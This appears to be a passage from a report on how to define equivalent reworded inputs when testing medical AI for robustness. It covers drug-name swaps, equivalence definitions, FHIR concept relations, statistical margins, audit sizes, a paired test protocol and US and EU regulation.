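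Replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" is harmless in a question about whether the drug irritates the stomach, but a swap is not harmless when the brand name specifies something that the generic name leaves open. Gallifant and colleagues found such problems in their first, automatic swaps, so two physicians reviewed the questions and removed the faulty ones. One swap turned "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", which mixes a brand name with a generic one. Others replaced the name of an intravenous drug with the brand name of a cream. Insulin and thyroxine caused problems because the body also makes them, and a brand name makes no sense in a sentence about a patient's own insulin.

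Replacing a combination product's name with only one of its ingredients can cause harm. Percocet contains oxycodone and paracetamol, so changing "Percocet" to "oxycodone" hides the paracetamol. A patient who then takes more paracetamol for a headache could exceed the safe dose.

How quickly a drug is released matters when the text gives a dosing schedule. Patients take ordinary oxycodone every four to six hours, while OxyContin releases the same drug over twelve. Changing "oxycodone 10 mg every four hours" to "OxyContin 10 mg every four hours" could lead to a dangerous overdose, even though the active ingredient and the number of milligrams are the same.

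With drugs that have a narrow dose range, even replacing a brand name with the generic name can lose an instruction. Tacrolimus prevents the rejection of a transplanted organ, but a slightly low dose risks rejection and a slightly high one can damage the kidneys. Patients take the Prograf brand twice a day and the Advagraf brand once, and Britain's medicines regulator tells doctors to prescribe tacrolimus by brand. Changing "continue Prograf" to "continue tacrolimus" therefore alters the meaning of a prescription, though the two are equivalent in a question about how the drug works.

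### "Kidneys not great"

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes vague wording among its neutral edits. The benchmark has 92 questions about lung cancer, and its mildest level of rewording uses synonyms and casual language "while retaining all clinical facts". One example replaces a reduced estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, with "kidneys not great".

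The same rules forbid changing any numerical value, and the software is supposed to reject edits that break them, so the example may be meant only for questions that contain "reduced eGFR" without a number. Even then, the edit loses the fact that the problem is poor filtration, because "kidneys not great" could also describe kidney stones or repeated infections. If the original gives a number, the edit loses much more. An eGFR of 58, 38 or 22 could each count as "not great", but the US label for the diabetes drug metformin allows a patient to start it at 58, advises against starting at 38 and forbids it at 22.

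Chen and colleagues keep the scoring criteria fixed when they reword a question, and the essential criteria can include a threshold with its unit. If the original question gave the eGFR, the reworded one left it out, and the criteria required a decision based on it, a model could lose marks for responding with a sensible request for the missing value.

The paper details the effect of rewording for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was moderately robust to this level, with the largest drop on questions where the evidence was incomplete. There are only seven such questions, and the same level includes harmless edits such as abbreviating "non-ST-elevation MI" to "NSTEMI", so the drop doesn't show how much of the effect came from missing information.

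Whether an edit is clinically neutral depends on the decision the doctor is making. Suppose a patient has type 2 diabetes, an eGFR of 38 and an 8 mm lung nodule, and an edit replaces "an eGFR of 38" with "kidneys not great". If the doctor is deciding when to repeat the chest scan, the edit is neutral, because the interval depends on the nodule and the patient's cancer risk, and the scan normally needs no contrast dye that might strain the kidneys. A model that gives a different interval after the edit has made a mistake.

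If the doctor is deciding whether to start metformin, the edit removes the deciding fact. A good model should therefore advise against the drug when given the original text and ask for the eGFR when given the edited one.

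## Ways to define an equivalent input for a safety test

Whether "kidneys not great" can replace an eGFR of 38 depends on what the doctor is deciding, but an evaluator has to settle such questions before a test begins, with a definition that other people can apply. At least five definitions are possible, and each gives the wrong answer for some edits.

| Two texts are equivalent if | Wrongly accepted edit | Wrongly rejected edit |
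|---|---|---|
| their similarity score is at least t | "take with food" → "take without food" | "on an empty stomach" → "an hour before meals or two hours after" |
| each implies the other | "5 mg" → "5.0 mg" on a printed chart | "asthma since childhood" → "asthma", in a question about a broken wrist |
| the question has the same correct answer | chest pain "for ten minutes" → "for two days", when the answer is "order an ECG" | "1 g" → "1,000 mg", when the answer key stores the dose as exact text |
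| their protected facts match | "allergic to penicillin" → "allergic to latex" | a pulse of 72 → 74, in a question about an ear infection |
| experts justify the same decision | a deleted penicillin allergy, when doctors would choose another antibiotic anyway | any edit on which doctors are divided, even a harmless one |

A similarity threshold is easiest to defend when the edits are limited to harmless kinds. If a program should change only spaces and capital letters, a low similarity score is an easily computed sign that it has malfunctioned.

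Two-way entailment suits a text with many possible uses because the evaluator doesn't have to predict which details will matter. But two texts can imply each other and still differ in risk. For example, "5 mg" and "5.0 mg" state the same dose. A reader who misses the decimal point in "5.0 mg" will see 50 mg, so medication-safety organisations advise against the extra zero.

The same-answer definition, which Romanou and colleagues use, works best for exams where only one answer is defensible. The answer also has to be detailed enough to reflect differences that matter. For example, "Order an ECG" is right for two patients whose chest pain began at different times, but the treatment of a heart attack depends partly on when the pain began.

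Under the protected-facts definition, the evaluator extracts eight kinds of detail from both texts: negation, timing, side, severity, dose, number, certainty and who is meant. Every detail has to match and stay attached to its drug or finding, because a list of doses alone would look the same if two drugs' doses were swapped. The main advantage is that clinicians can agree on the list in advance and see why an edit failed. The latex example passes because none of the eight kinds covers the substance that causes an allergy.

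For the expert definition, different doctors read the two versions, and each doctor decides what to do and explains why. The edit passes if the decisions match and the text supports them. This comes closest to what a safety test is for, but it is noisy. Suppose 70 percent of doctors who read a text would operate and the rest would wait. A panel of three then has a majority for surgery with probability

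0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

so two panels that read the identical text disagree with probability 2 × 0.784 × 0.216, or about 34 percent. With panels of nine, the figure is still 18 percent. An evaluator who uses this definition should therefore also measure how often panels disagree about unchanged texts.

### One medication instruction under all five definitions

Take an invented instruction for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis:

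> Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, and skip the dose if you have a fever.

Methotrexate weakens the immune system and can damage the bone marrow. Changing "once" to "twice" doubles the weekly dose. If "fever" is changed to "headache", a patient with a serious infection might keep taking the drug. A third edit rewords the whole instruction: "Once every seven days, take four 2.5 mg methotrexate tablets, but leave them out if you are feverish." For a patient who has 2.5 mg tablets, this is equivalent to the original.

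The table measures similarity by token Jaccard, with a threshold of 0.80. Both one-word edits score 15/17 (0.88), and the rewording scores 6/28 (0.21). The same-answer definition uses the test question "I took my dose this morning and feel well. Should I take another tonight?" The experts have the broader task of deciding how much the patient should take, when to take it, and when to skip a dose.

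| Definition | "once" → "twice" | "fever" → "headache" | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) | rejects (wrong) |
| Two-way entailment | rejects | rejects | rejects (wrong) |
| Same correct answer | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) | accepts |
| Protected facts | rejects | accepts (wrong) | accepts, if the program multiplies 4 by 2.5 |
| Same expert decision | rejects | rejects | accepts |

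Two-way entailment fails on the rewording because the original doesn't give a tablet strength. If the evaluator put the strength before both texts as context, a good entailment model should accept the rewording.

The experts get all three right only because their task covers the dose, the schedule and the exceptions. If they were asked only about tonight's dose, they would accept both dangerous edits too. That would be right for tonight's dose but wrong for a leaflet the patient will use for months, so the definition has to state which decision the text is meant to support.

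For a safety test, the expert definition is probably the best choice, with the protected facts as a first screen that takes less work. When the experts reject an edit that passed the screen, the evaluator can add the missing kind of fact to the list. In this example, the evaluator would add the symptom that means the patient should skip a dose.

### Moving patient questionnaires to new formats

Clinical researchers faced a similar problem when they moved questionnaires from paper to screens. A drug trial may rely on patients' own reports of pain or fatigue, so the new version has to measure the same thing as the old one. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, set out how much evidence is needed to show this. Its report, *Recommendations on evidence needed to support measurement equivalence* (Coons, Gwaltney and Hays, 2009), grades a change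 by how much it could affect the content, meaning or interpretation of the questions.

| Size of the change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Minor | interviews about how patients understand the questions, and a test of whether they can use the device |
| More substantive | a study comparing the results from the two versions |
| Substantial | full testing of the questionnaire's measurement properties |

Replacing "circle your answer" with "tap your answer" would presumably be minor, but changing "in the past week" to "in the past month" would not, even though only one word differs. Both edits would probably get high similarity scores.

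By 2023 researchers had compared paper and electronic versions many times. In *Updated Recommendations on Evidence Needed to Support Measurement Comparability*, an update for ISPOR, O'Donohoe, Reasner and Kovacs (2023) advise checking first whether the existing evidence is good enough. They consider further testing unnecessary if that evidence is good enough and the team follows best practice for a faithful transfer, even when patients in the same trial use different devices.

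Designers of robustness tests could build up evidence in the same way. If clinicians had repeatedly found that expanding a fixed list of abbreviations left their decisions unchanged, the designers of a new test wouldn't need to check this again. But the questionnaire evidence itself doesn't apply to robustness tests, because it mostly concerns how the same questions are presented, while a robustness test often rewrites the content.

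The interviews also need criteria for judging from their results whether two versions are equivalent. Martin and McCarrier, in *STANDARDIZING CRITERIA FOR COGNITIVE ASSESSMENT OF PAPER-TO-ELECTRONIC EQUIVALENCE OF PROS*, drew on more than 500 interviews about 55 questionnaires. They found no consensus on such criteria and proposed their own.

Translating a questionnaire takes more work. Typically two translators work separately and reconcile their versions, and a third, who hasn't seen the original, translates the result back into the first language. The team compares this back-translation with the original and revises the translation. Interviewers then ask patients who speak the new language to explain each question in their own words. These interviews can expose an error that the back-translation has hidden, as happened in the farm-machinery manual when a weakened "should" was translated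 back as "must".

Evaluators of AI systems can easily use the same interview. A clinician who hasn't seen the original report reads the edited text and explains what the patient has and what should happen next. A second person then compares the explanation with the original. If the clinician read the edited methotrexate instruction and said the patient should skip the dose for a headache, the second person would immediately see that the edit had changed the meaning.

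### Broader and narrower concepts

A yes-or-no verdict on equivalence doesn't record how two texts differ. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a better vocabulary for this. Hospitals and insurers often use different codes for the same diseases and drugs, and a FHIR "concept map" records how a source concept in one system relates to a target concept in another. HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023), from the organisation that publishes FHIR, lists five relations:

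- equivalent, when the definitions mean the same thing
- source narrower than target
- source broader than target
- related, when the exact relationship is unknown
- not related.

If the original text is the source and the edited text is the target, changing "OxyContin" to "oxycodone" makes the source narrower than the target, because the edit drops the fact that the drug is released slowly. Changing "oxycodone" to "OxyContin" makes the source broader, because the edit specifies a slow-release form that the original left open. Neither pair is equivalent, but the tester should handle them differently. A good model may need to ask a question if the edit removed a detail, but it may give a confident answer that is wrong for the patient if the edit invented one.

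HL7's *Resource ConceptMap* adds that a mapping runs one way, so users can't assume the reverse is valid. Each mapping is also meant for a particular use. A hospital might map a precise diagnosis to a broad category to analyse data, but billing the same patient may require the most specific code, and more information to choose it. A mapping can also depend on other data. An evaluator could apply this to drug names by allowing "ibuprofen" to become "Advil" only if the record shows that the patient takes it by mouth.

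Once a map is past the draft stage, FHIR requires a comment wherever the source is broader than the target or unrelated to it, but not where the source is narrower. That makes sense for sorting records into categories, which always loses some detail. A safety test should require a written reason when the source is narrower too, because treatment can depend on the lost detail, as with the edit to "kidneys not great". FHIR also doesn't test whether the recorded relations are right, so their accuracy depends on the judgement of the person who assigns them.

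### Equivalence margins

Finding no significant difference between two sets of results doesn't show that they are equivalent, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. To show equivalence, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference. (This is unrelated to Baral's margin for edited statutes.) The evaluator then calculates a confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The usual choice is a 90 percent interval, which gives at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly claiming equivalence.

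Suppose that a model answers n questions in their original and reworded forms. It gets b of them right only in the original wording and c of them right only in the new wording. Its accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, and the standard error of that fall is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The table shows two invented tests with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
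| Questions (n) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Right only in the original wording (b) | 6 | 75 |
| Right only in the new wording (c) | 2 | 45 |
| Fall in accuracy | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| 90 percent interval | −0.6 to 8.6 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Significant difference? | no (p = 0.29) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | not shown | yes |

A developer who reported only the significance tests would draw the wrong conclusion from both. The small test's results are compatible with a loss of more than 8 points, while the large one detected a real difference too small to matter by the chosen standard. The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could decide after seeing the small test's results that a 9-point loss is tolerable and declare the model robust.

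An average can also hide individual harm. In the large test, 120 questions went from right to wrong or wrong to right, and the 1.5-point fall in accuracy doesn't show whether any of the new errors would injure a patient. For a safety test, it is better to set the margin on the rate of harmful errors than on overall accuracy.

A model's steady accuracy also cannot show that the rewordings kept their meaning. When patients complete a questionnaire on paper and on a tablet, their answers are reasonable evidence of whether the two versions are equivalent, because the questionnaire is meant to measure patients. A robustness test evaluates the model, which may give the same answer to two versions because they are equivalent or because an added "not" had no effect on its output. Someone has to establish separately what the inputs mean.

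### How many edits to audit

Suppose that clinicians check a random sample of n edits and find that none has changed the meaning. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an audit of 300 edits finds no failures, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.99 percent, but not that it is zero. For n edits without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so bounding the rate at 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 edits without a failure.

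| Failures found in 300 edits | Observed rate | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The bound applies only to the mixture of edits in the sample. If the 300 edits include 30 from each of ten types, a clean result gives a bound of 9.5 percent for each type. A test could therefore pass its overall audit while nearly one in ten of its dose edits was faulty. To bound each type at 1 percent, the clinicians would have to check about 300 edits of each, or 3,000 in all. If that is too many, an evaluator could concentrate on the types where faulty edits would do the most harm, such as doses and negations.

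The calculation also assumes independent edits and perfect auditors. Ten rewrites of each of 30 questions provide less information than one rewrite of each of 300, because a difficult question can make all of its rewrites faulty. If the clinicians notice only 80 percent of the faulty edits, the bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.

As with the reworded exam questions, an audit of accepted edits doesn't give the check's false acceptance rate.

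### A paired test protocol

A test that uses only harmless rewrites rewards a model for never changing its answer. A test can avoid this by pairing each harmless rewrite with a minimal edit that should change the answer. For the methotrexate instruction, the question could be how much the patient should take over the next four weeks. Changing "once a week" to "once every seven days" should leave the answer at 40 mg, while changing it to "twice a week" should raise the answer to 80 mg.

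A full protocol could run as follows.

1. The evaluator writes down the decision the system supports, the protected facts, the types of edit and the highest acceptable error rates.
2. Editors make both kinds of change to the same full text, and alter about the same number of words each time. This avoids the imbalance that distorted the ReEvalMed results.
3. Clinicians who don't know the purpose of each edit give the correct answer for each version and their reasons. No clinician sees two versions of the same text.
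4. The evaluator reports disputed pairs separately instead of forcing a label on them.
5. The tested model answers every version, and answers the unchanged text several times to show how much it varies by chance.

The report should then give two error rates for each type of edit. One is the share of harmless rewrites on which the model changed its answer. The other is the share of meaning-changing edits on which it failed to give the new correct answer, which includes changing to a different wrong one. An invented result might look like this:

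| Type of edit | Harmless rewrites: answer changed | Meaning-changing edits: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3 of 300 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Timing | 9 of 300 (3%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Dose | 6 of 300 (2%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

An ordinary robustness test would include only the middle column. The model would look good because it changed its answer only 2 percent of the time, even though it gets one in five changed doses wrong. Averaging the last column would also partly hide this problem, because the overall rate is 10 percent.

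The evaluator can run an equivalence check on the same 1,800 pairs. The share of meaning-changing edits it accepts is its false acceptance rate, and the share of harmless rewrites it rejects is its false rejection rate. If the check accepted none of the 300 altered negations but 40 of the 300 altered doses, the evaluator could use it to screen negations in later tests and send dose edits to a clinician. For long texts such as consultation notes, the check would probably have to compare the texts one fact at a time.

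The protocol takes a lot of clinicians' time, and planted edits may be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were in the consultation notes. Adding real errors from transcripts, translations and drafts would help with the second problem, though there may be too few of some kinds to give a useful rate.

### What American and European rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its general guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers their design, testing and documentation, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months included finalising the draft and drafting guidance on generative AI. The agency's *Marketing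 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it concerns planned changes to a device, not changes to the wording of its inputs.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is closer to the subject. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes ten proposed elements for benchmarking a device. The robustness element would examine repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. Another element would test dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values, so it could include edits that should change the answer.

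The proposals would also have manufacturers specify their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The experts who judge the answers, and any LLM judge, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. These measures would suit a paired test well, but Innolitics lists paraphrases without giving a rule for deciding whether each one keeps the original meaning.

The discussion paper sets no requirements. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects from manufacturers. According to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, so the proposals could still change a good deal.

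Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which will be binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them, and must be protected against inputs designed to make them fail. The article asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not define an equivalent input.

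As of December 2026, these duties don't yet bind makers of medical devices that contain AI. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, they apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028.

The duty of resilience to errors will be hard to apply to text without a definition of equivalence. A misspelt drug name and a missing "not" can both be typing errors. A system should usually recognise the intended drug, but it cannot restore the "not" if nothing in the surrounding text suggests that it is missing. If another part of the record contradicts the sentence, a resilient system should prompt the user to confirm which is correct.
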